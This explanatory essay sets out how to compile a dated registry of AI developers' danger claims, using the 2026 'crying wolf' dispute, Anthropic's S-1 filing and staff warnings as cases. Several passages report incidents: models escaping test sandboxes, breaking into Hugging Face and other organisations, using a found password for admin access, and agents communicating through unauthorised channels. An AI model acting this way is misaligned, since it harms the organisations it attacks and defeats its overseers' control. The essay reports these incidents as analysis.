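# Compiling a dated registry of AI developers' danger claims, and the selection biases involved

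## What is a registry of AI developers' danger claims, and what is it for?

A registry of AI developers' danger claims is a dated list of the warnings that AI companies give about their own technology. Developers here are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. A danger claim is a developer's public statement that its present or future AI can or will cause serious harm. The compilers choose entries by written rules, copy each claim word for word with its source and date, and write down in advance what would count as the claim coming true. The registry is meant to show how often such warnings turn out to be right, which is hard to judge from memory.

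People argued about exactly that from June to October 2026, and almost everyone in the argument relied on memory.

### The "crying wolf" dispute of 2026

The oldest case in the dispute dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-generating model, GPT-2, but held back the full version, citing concerns about misuse. Retellings usually shorten this to "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released the model in stages, ending with the full version that November. By then, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms had not materialised, probably in part because alternatives were already available. In April 2026 Anthropic also limited access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software.

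About two months later, Anthropic added guardrails and put Mythos on general sale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took this as proof of a routine of "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that the world had not ended, and that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had since moved to Anthropic.

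On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an unusually automated break-in, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to get it. In response, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had hacked three outside organisations, as reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

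Many people saw these events as old warnings coming true. *We have been warned*, an essay in the newsletter Longer Ramblings, argues that people had predicted such behaviour for decades and that the Hugging Face break-in was as clear an example as anyone could hope for. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* includes the phrase "the world's most predictable thing". Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, telling his team to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

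Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the incident fell well short of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, and OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' guardrails for the test. In the autumn, after new warnings from Amodei and others, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) listed the industry's past claims about lost jobs, imminent "unimaginable" risks and loss of control in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, and concluded, "None of that has come to pass."

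### A handful of cases on each side

Marcus argued from two cases. Jones had about half a dozen, but three of them concern the end of spam, life in the metaverse and a human landing on Mars. Only two predictions on Jones's list have deadlines. Bill Gates promised in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk forecast, in a prediction Jones dates to fifteen years earlier, that a person would be on Mars within ten. Both predictions failed. The AI warnings on the list have no deadline by which anyone could judge them wrong.

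The people who felt vindicated did not have much more evidence. They cited one spectacular event, a few smaller ones and "decades" of prediction, but no dated statement by a developer that the event confirmed. Much of the older prediction came from people outside the companies. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces it to the mathematicians Alan Turing, in 1951, and Norbert Wiener, less than a decade later. Even if the Hugging Face event proves Turing right, it is little evidence of how far to trust OpenAI.

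The two sides even scored the same warning in opposite ways. Jones listed loss of control among the things that never happened, but less than three months earlier, Booth had reported observers calling the Hugging Face break-in the first real-world case of it. Both readings were possible because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a loss of control. For example, it was unclear whether it was enough for models to slip out of a test for several days and steal an answer key, or whether they also had to resist being shut down.

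With so few cases, a single event can also change the verdict substantially. In July, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the attack showed Mythos "is no fluke", while still complaining that the companies love "playing the doom card". He was right to consider the new evidence, but a track record that changes this much with one data point was too thin to rely on. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, saw a risk that people on his own side would also read too much into the incident. He suspected that some of the models involved had never received alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its makers intend), and he warned that people who treated the incident as proof that such training fails could look foolish when more evidence came out.

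The most careful attempt at a check was probably Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It compares the attack with earlier expert assessments and test results. In one set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a corporate network. Epoch AI concluded that the details of the attack would have been hard to foresee but the capability should have surprised no one. This comparison is much closer to what a registry would allow, because the evidence was older than the attack. But Epoch AI chose which older evidence to look at after learning what had happened, and most of that evidence was measurements by outsiders, so it bears only indirectly on whether developers' warnings are reliable.

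### What a registry contains

A registry would hold every warning that met its rules, including the dull ones that nobody remembers. Each entry needs a window, the period within which the predicted event is supposed to happen or become possible. Gates's prediction about spam had a two-year window. Amodei warned in September 2026, as ABC7 reported, that large groups of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months, so his window closes in September 2027. Turing's prediction that machines would "eventually" take control has no window, so no one can ever mark it wrong.

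Each entry also needs resolution criteria, the written test that decides whether the claim came true. A claim resolves when someone applies that test and reaches a verdict. It is a hit if it met the criteria within its window and a miss if it did not. If the compilers can no longer apply the criteria, for example because the developer withdrew the model before anyone could test it, they annul the entry, which means closing it without a verdict.

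The basic result is a simple fraction. With *h* hits and *m* misses, the hit rate is

*h* / (*h* + *m*)

and the annulled and still-open claims stay out of it. Take an invented registry of 60 claims, with 12 hits, 18 misses, 5 annulled entries and 25 whose windows are still open. The hit rate is 12/30, or 40%. A critic could name six of the misses and a defender six of the hits, every example would be accurate, and a reader who heard both would have no way of getting to 40%.

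Of the more familiar things that resemble a registry, a list of quotations is the closest. In April 2026 a commenter in a forum thread, surprisetalk's *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (2026), asked for "a compilation of all these classic OpenAI moments" and suggested GPT-2, an image model supposedly too scary to release, and rumours of secret breakthroughs. The commenter picked these examples because they look silly now, so counting the failures among them would only reflect how they were chosen. Adding dates is not enough to fix such a list. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, laid out six months of the company's history as a timeline, from a 19,000-word warning essay to a shutdown by the White House, but a timeline provides no test of whether the essay was right.

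A database of AI incidents starts with things that went wrong, rather than with warnings. OpenAI publishes a small one about its own models, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, arranged by month. Such a database leaves out warnings that came to nothing, so it can't be used to calculate what share of warnings came true. The compilers of a registry would still rely on incident records to resolve claims, so gaps in those records would affect their results. Booth noted that new laws in California and New York require large developers to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Two of the three organisations that Claude hacked had not noticed, according to Chan. Anthropic itself found the earliest of those intrusions, from April, only in its July review, so a correct warning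 can appear wrong for months.

Unlike entrants in a forecasting contest, who answer the organisers' questions with probabilities, AI developers choose what to warn about. An executive might warn of something in an interview, for their own reasons and often without a number, and the compilers then have to turn the remark into a testable claim. A company that warned only of near-certainties would score better than one that warned early of unlikely disasters, but its warnings would not necessarily be more useful.

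### The documents behind the claims

Many danger claims come from company documents rather than interviews. A safety policy is a developer's published account of which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the policy says will trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can use tools, without human help, to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

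After the Hugging Face attack, safety experts said that OpenAI's models had reached this threshold. Platformer asked the company whether they had and got no answer. Epoch AI counted at least three unknown vulnerabilities across the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, but the threshold's wording leaves open whether that is "many" and whether a model-hosting company runs "critical systems". Even so, a statement that a model has crossed a written threshold is much easier to test than a remark about unimaginable risks.

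According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) described an earlier version of the model escaping from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, getting onto the internet and posting details of its method on public websites. Anthropic also judged the model's risks manageable. That is close to a reassurance, which is a public statement by a developer that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that the developer does not expect a harm. The registry should include reassurances too, because without them it could be used to identify developers who exaggerated a danger but not those who were complacent about one.

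### Who would use it, and what has to be decided first

A registry lets users work out how often a given source's claims of a given kind came true. A regulator could check that record when a company announces that its next model is dangerous and asks for corresponding rules. Jones complained mainly that journalists repeat alarming percentages without asking for evidence, and a reporter with a registry could at least print the speaker's record next to the new percentage. Researchers could compare claims in official reports with those in executives' interviews, and a developer could check whether its own staff habitually warn too early.

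A hit rate can't show why companies issue warnings, though, and much of the 2026 dispute was about motive. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, whatever the speaker intends. If he is right, even warnings that all proved correct could also have been good for business.

Anyone who builds a registry has to decide whose statements count as a developer's claims. Jones grouped Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, with Bill Gates as "Tech Bros." A reader judging Anthropic needs to know whether an employee's personal estimate counts as the company's claim.

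The compilers also have to decide which wording of a claim to test. The Decoder reported in April that Anthropic planned to develop safeguards on a different model and then make Mythos-class models widely available. On that wording, the June release of Mythos with guardrails was roughly what the company had announced, though whether the guardrails were any good is a separate question. Marcus instead tested the release against the phrase "too dangerous to release" and treated it as a retreat.

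An entry is prospective if the compilers record it before anyone could know the outcome, and retrospective if they add it afterwards. Most participants in the dispute looked for old predictions when they already knew how things had turned out. It is very hard to read the wording of a retrospective entry without being influenced by what happened later.

How the compilers choose entries probably affects the result most. People remember GPT-2 because the warning looks foolish now, and they will remember Hugging Face because it made headlines around the world. They forget a claim about some obscure capability that came half true two years late. Selection bias is the error that occurs when some claims are more likely than others to enter the record for reasons linked to how they turned out. Collecting more remembered cases does not reduce it.

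## Whose statements count as the developer's?

People in a large company rarely share one view of its technology. Seven weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, one of its researchers resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. A senior colleague agreed and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. The filing also included a sentence on the subject, worded much more carefully. Anyone testing Anthropic's warnings has to decide which of these statements count as the company's.

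A registry can handle this by giving each entry a source class, ranging from documents that legally bind the company to anonymous remarks. The classes differ in who approves the text, the consequences of a false statement, and whether the speaker benefits from sounding more or less alarmed.

### Filings and reports that the law requires

A company that sells shares to the US public for the first time files a registration statement, usually an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its directors and senior officers sign the statement, and outside lawyers go over the wording. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Wilson Sonsini as the law firm for Anthropic's filing. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the document without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

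The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans, if they attach meaningful warnings. The Act excludes initial public offerings, so it did not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's S-1, though courts may still dismiss a suit over a forecast that came with specific warnings, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the company can now use the Act's protection for forecasts in its annual reports. The compilers should therefore label IPO filings and annual reports separately.

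These rules encourage companies to list many risks, because investors may sue over an omitted risk that came true but have little reason to sue over a listed one that didn't. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A registry that scored every risk factor as a forecast would record many misses, which would reveal very little about the company's judgement.

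It is hard to tell whether the sentence that made the headlines states Anthropic's own view. Ortutay describes the filing as discussing "concerns" that advanced AI, without sufficient safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged the concern even "within our organization". Reporting that people are worried, including some of one's own staff, is weaker than agreeing with them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also noticed this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at length about risks to investors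 and said little about risks to everyone else.

In early September, *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), published by the content-marketing site State of AI, predicted that the S-1 would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Much of the S-1 fits this prediction. For example, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for its safety measures, and listed "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" among the consequences. But Anthropic also mentioned existential risk explicitly, so the prediction was only partly right.

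The filing's most useful passages for a registry are probably those about past events. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they cover the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then reached someone's personal information. Companies have a legal reason to report such events plainly. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over reports that still made a privacy risk seem hypothetical after the company had found a real problem.

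California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so a blog post could break it, and perhaps a chief executive's interview could too. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith, so an honest forecast can turn out wrong without breaking the law. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on the third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz cites.

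The European Union asks developers for more detail, but the public sees less of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to send the EU's AI Office a model report before they put a covered model on the market. The report sets out the risks they assessed and why they consider those risks acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to its requests for information. A developer writes a model report to justify releasing a model, so it has an incentive to reassure, whereas in an S-1 it has an incentive to warn.

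### How specific annual reports have been

The best evidence on ordinary filings comes from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025). They searched more than 30,000 annual reports for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The reports came from over 7,000 US public companies and covered 2020 to 2024. Over that period, the share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%.

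The researchers then closely read the 2024 reports of 50 companies: the ten largest technology firms, twenty companies chosen at random, and twenty that had just listed AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently sorted 444 sentences by type of risk. Legal and competitive risks dominated, such as the cost of complying with new rules or the fear of falling behind. Stock phrases were common in all three groups, though the researchers did not measure how common. The big technology firms often attributed harms to misuse by third parties and rarely acknowledged their own part.

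None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about dangerous AI capabilities. They included Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind had published a safety policy with thresholds for such capabilities in May 2024. A registry built only from annual reports would have missed that policy. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, so they filed no annual reports. Anthropic's S-1 is far more specific than anything the researchers describe, but it is a single document written for a share offering, which is an unusual occasion.

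### Safety policies, testimony and company posts

Developers write and approve their own safety policies and system cards. SB 53 gives these documents some legal force by forbidding large developers to make materially false statements about whether they are following their published safety framework. Developers can still rewrite the framework. For example, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its policy in February 2026 (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The compilers therefore need to record which version of a policy a claim relied on.

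Developers have conflicting incentives when they write these documents. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer may have to add expensive safeguards or stop work, which is a reason to find that the model falls just short. But a frightening test result is also good advertising, because it makes the model look powerful.

Submissions and testimony to governments usually carry the name of the company or a senior officer. Knowingly false testimony under oath is perjury, and a knowingly false written statement to a federal agency can also be a crime, but neither rule applies to a sincere forecast. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, and Anthropic included its official forecast of "powerful AI" in a submission to the White House in March 2025. Both forecasts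 include dates, unlike the S-1.

Companies talk to governments because they want something, so the compilers should note what the speaker was asking for. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models should test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. A company has a reason to stress the danger if it wants such rules and to play it down if it opposes them.

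Company blog posts are less formal, but the company still decides to publish them. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in a post for Anthropic that AI was heading towards designing and training its own successors, and Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause. The post belongs in the company's class because Anthropic published it, even though it carries their names. Apart from SB 53, the main legal risk is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers materially false statements in connection with trading in securities if the speaker knew they were false or was reckless about it. The rule applies to blog posts and interviews as well as filings, and it matters much more to Anthropic now that anyone can buy its shares.

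### Executives and current employees

An executive may need no one else's approval to publish an essay or give an interview. Amodei put *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about humanity's readiness for "almost unimaginable power", on his own website. He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. If a guess like that is wrong, he loses some reputation and probably nothing else.

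People disagree about whether executives overstate or understate the danger in public. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to bring in regulation that suits them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, claimed that executives soften their wording for the press and are more frightened in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI that may be more capable than its supervisors), said that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Coxon and Marks were well placed to know, but outsiders can't check private conversations. The compilers should record the words as spoken and not correct for either bias.

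Posts by current staff raise a different difficulty, because one post may mix the company's position with the author's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon's resignation. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

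That reply needs at least three entries. The "we" could mean Anthropic, its researchers or AI developers in general. The number is Hubinger's own. Although The Next Web called him a "serving executive", it stressed that he had given a personal estimate and not a company forecast. The remark about the missing plan, by contrast, describes the company's work and comes from the person who runs that work. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he also judged the risk from current models to be low. The registry should also include this reassurance, which most headlines left out, according to State of AI.

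Marks also replied, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. This is partly a claim about what other people believe, which a survey of developers could confirm even if the danger never arrived. The compilers should therefore record that claim separately from the prediction itself.

Employees with shares gain if a warning makes the company look powerful, but they risk their jobs if it embarrasses their employer. State of AI doubted that Anthropic had staged the exchange, since no bank selling a company's shares wants that company's alignment lead to announce that there is no plan. That is a fairly good argument against a coordinated stunt, but it isn't evidence that the 10% figure is accurate.

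### Departing staff and anonymous insiders

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. No company approved the post, and he was no longer an employee when he published it. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to their managers, but it does not cover social media posts.

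His incentives are unusually well documented. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and attention can be an incentive too, but it is not an obvious reason to leave the industry. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone who quoted only the resignation post would miss.

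Coxon's most testable statement was also missing from the viral post. According to State of AI, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The statement gives a time frame, but it is a former employee's view. Anthropic never said it, so it should not count against the company if it proves wrong.

Resignations also give a skewed picture of staff opinion, because people who leave out of alarm sometimes publish a letter, while nobody reports that unalarmed colleagues stayed. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's safeguards research lead, published such a letter in February.

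Readers cannot check even the job of an anonymous insider. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Anonymous insiders may be the only class of speaker to reveal findings that developers never publish. They risk their jobs if their employers identify them, but they face few other consequences for a false statement. Some may also want to influence an argument inside the company, and Mills described employees who feared that executives would put profit before safety.

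The number of sources should be interpreted carefully, because Mills spoke to people outside the companies as well as inside and did not report how many employees share the fear. An article with more than two dozen sources should still count as one entry. In September Axios had already mentioned conversations with dozens of insiders over several months, so some of the same people may have been sources for both stories. If the compilers counted sources instead of statements, a few employees who often talk to reporters could enter the registry many times.

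The companies' replies are official statements, even though they appeared in the same article as the anonymous ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

### Official texts only, or everything?

The argument for admitting only official texts is that a company can't disown its S-1 or its system card. But these texts are few and cautious, and the S-1 warnings that drew the most attention give no date by which they could be proved wrong. Comparing the statements on extinction from people at Anthropic makes these limits clear.

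| Speaker | Source class | Probability | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its S-1 | Securities filing | None | None |
| Dario Amodei | Executive | 10–25% | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger | Current staff | Over 10% | Ten years |
| Samuel Marks | Current staff | None | "Next few years" |
| Jacob Coxon | Departing staff | None | End of the decade |

Only Hubinger gave both a number and a time frame. A registry limited to official texts would include only the first of the five rows. It would also omit Amodei's September warning about AI agents seizing the internet, one of the few warnings with a deadline less than a year away.

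Counting everything employees say as the developer's statement has a worse flaw, because staff disagree. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills thought the problem of controlling the models was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely. Under that rule, someone at Anthropic will have predicted almost any outcome, so "Anthropic warned us" will be true of almost anything that happens.

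One compromise is to record every class of statement, label each entry by class and never pool the classes by default, because pooling can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose 8 of Company A's 10 official claims came true, as did 10 of 40 claims by its staff. For Company B, the figures are 14 of 20 and 1 of 5. Company A has the higher rate in each class, but its pooled rate is lower, at 36% against 60%, because most of its claims came from staff.

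| | Official claims | Staff claims | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8/10 (80%) | 10/40 (25%) | 18/50 (36%) |
| Company B | 14/20 (70%) | 1/5 (20%) | 15/25 (60%) |

Company A has the better record in both classes, but Company B looks far better when the classes are pooled. This is Simpson's paradox. It happens because Company A's employees post more, and staff claims come true less often at both companies. A developer could therefore improve its pooled score by telling its staff not to make claims.

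Separating the classes leaves fewer claims in each. With 8 hits out of 10, and treating the claims as independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to distinguish Company A from Company B. The registry can't stop users from pooling the classes to get a single figure, but it can publish the separate rates first and require anyone who reports a combined rate to give the mix of classes behind it. It should also link entries that repeat the same claim. The five statements on extinction, for example, mostly concern one possible event, so five verdicts on it would not be five independent tests.

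Labelling everything seems clearly better than either alternative, because users can discard the classes they distrust but can't recover entries the compilers never made.

### When an executive speaks for the company

The compilers still need a rule for the middle of the range, where a chief executive may be speaking for the company or only for himself. US courts face a similar question when deciding whether a person's words can be used as evidence against their employer. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement can count against a company if the company authorised the speaker, if it adopted the statement as its own, or if an employee made the statement about a matter within their job while still employed. Under that last test, Hubinger's remark about the missing plan could probably count against Anthropic, but Coxon's post could not, because he had already resigned.

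A registry needs something narrower, since it asks what the company claimed and not what a court may hear. A workable rule is that an executive's statement counts as the company's in any of three cases:

- The company published it, or the executive delivered it on the company's behalf, as in testimony.
- The executive was speaking in an official role about the company's own models, tests or plans, and did not present it as a personal view.
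- The company later adopted it in an official text or through a spokesperson.

All other statements stay in the executive class, as do personal probability estimates, no matter who gives them. A developer's silence never counts as adopting a statement. For example, Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Coxon's resignation when The Next Web published its article, but that doesn't mean the company agreed with Hubinger.

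Under this rule, Amodei's 10–25% estimate remains his own. His warning about agents seizing the internet concerns AI in general, so it also remains his own unless Anthropic repeats it officially. A company can also adopt only part of a proposal. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as accepting the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal for "pacing the frontier" but making the rest depend on the whole industry. On that reading, only the accepted part would become Anthropic's position. The proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development counts as the company's because it appeared on OpenAI's website. It would count even if Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not also endorsed it on X.

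Critics could object that separating executives' statements from official ones lets a company raise the alarm through its chief executive's essays while its lawyers hedge in filings. Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, so it evidently expects his conduct to affect the business. The answer is to publish executives' statements under the company's name, next to its official ones. Readers will then be able to see whether Amodei's warnings prove much more or less accurate than Anthropic's.

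## When does a statement count as a danger claim, and what exactly does it claim?

After identifying who made a statement, the compilers have to decide whether it is a danger claim, meaning one that says a developer's AI can or will cause serious harm. Many alarming sentences don't say this. When Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI, he was giving advice, which can't come true. His January remark about "almost unimaginable power" doesn't name a harm.

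The September essay also contains several sentences that qualify as danger claims. For example, Amodei wrote that AI's growing role in building its own successors could outrun people's ability to control it. He also wrote that the swarm (a large group of AI agents working together) that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. The compilers should therefore make a separate entry for each claim, even if several come from one document.

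### Five kinds of claim

What would prove a claim wrong depends on its kind.

| Kind | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about an existing model | Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws | Outsiders check the flaws and most aren't real |
| Forecast of a capability | A model will be able to guide a novice through work on biological weapons this year | Tests at the deadline show that the best models can't |
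| Forecast of actual harm | AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Most of the jobs still exist at the deadline |
| Conditional warning | Damage will grow unless developers add guardrails | Nobody adds them and the damage doesn't grow |
| Bare probability over a long period | A chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade | No single outcome |

Findings are the easiest claims to check, provided the developer shares the evidence. Capability forecasts are harder to check, even when they have a deadline. In March 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei described ASL-3, a danger level at which a model could talk an unskilled person through tasks that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. He said Anthropic's models "may actually hit that this year". Two months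 later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it had not established whether the model had reached that level, so readers could score the forecast as right or wrong.

The jobs forecast comes from Amodei's January 2026 essay, as summarised in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Official statistics could settle most of it by January 2031, but the resolution criteria would still need a rule for separating jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to a recession.

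A conditional warning is only tested if its condition holds. In September, Amodei wrote that the damage from AI swarms would keep growing if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails". The word "necessary" makes this almost impossible to refute, because one can say the guardrails were sufficient if the damage doesn't grow, and that a necessary one was missing if it does. To test the claim, the compilers would have to list the necessary guardrails in advance. Reassurances can have the same flaw. In November, Amodei wrote of AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", but gave no test for which choices are right.

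Danger claims that give only a probability are the hardest to test. Suppose Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade is exactly 10%, and a sceptic's is 1%. If humanity survives the decade, Hubinger gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the sceptic gave it 0.99, so a reader should lower the odds on Hubinger's estimate over the sceptic's by only about 9%. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to update the registry. Such estimates become informative only when compilers can score many of them together, preferably about smaller events over shorter periods.

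### Warnings that survive when nothing happens

A claim that AI could cause a disaster is about an ability, so a year without a disaster doesn't refute it. How much a quiet year counts against the claim depends on how many people would have used the ability if it existed. Criminals would probably try a cheap new hacking technique within weeks, so a lack of such attacks would be fairly good evidence that the technique doesn't exist. An ability that only an unreleased model has might leave no trace. Forecasts worded with "could" therefore need to be checked by testing for the ability itself.

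A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that couldn't handle the new date. Little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Looking at places that ignored the warning can help resolve such arguments. If they were fine too, the precautions probably don't explain the good result.

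Amodei has started to act on his own warning. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and it has also pushed back its next model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate runaway self-improvement from far more dangerous abilities, an assumption he thinks is optimistic, the waits would add up to 84 days.

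If Amodei's September forecast fails, the two-week waits are unlikely to be the main reason, especially if companies that didn't wait also lack the ability. Broader changes might matter more. The compilers should log each response with its date, but still count a failed unconditional forecast as a miss. They should count a conditional warning as neither a hit nor a miss if its condition never held.

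Some claims will never have usable resolution criteria. The compilers should keep these claims in the registry, exclude them from the hit rate, and publish how many there are. Suppose a developer issues 50 warnings, of which 48 are too vague to test and the other two come true. Its hit rate is 100%, which is misleading unless readers know that only 4% of its warnings were testable. If the registry dropped vague claims, developers could also improve their record by being vaguer. Deciding that a claim is untestable takes judgement, and a coder might do so too readily when the claim's outcome would embarrass someone.

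### A full entry: the swarm that could take over the internet

In September Amodei wrote of "my worry that in 6–12 months such a swarm could be capable" of seizing "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", potentially at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under remote control. The wording is fairly precise for a danger claim, but the compilers still have to make several decisions to record it.

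| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker and source class | Dario Amodei, executive |
| Source and date | Essay on his own website, 12 September 2026 |
| Exact words | The whole sentence, including "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" |
| Kind | Forecast of a capability |
| Condition | The swarm is as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, and more capable |
| Window | 12 March to 12 September 2027 |
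| Implied probability | None stated |

The condition comes from the sentence before, where Amodei imagines a swarm with greater abilities than the original and a similar level of misalignment. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents in the original swarm that had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei forecasts what a stronger swarm could do, but doesn't say that one will arise.

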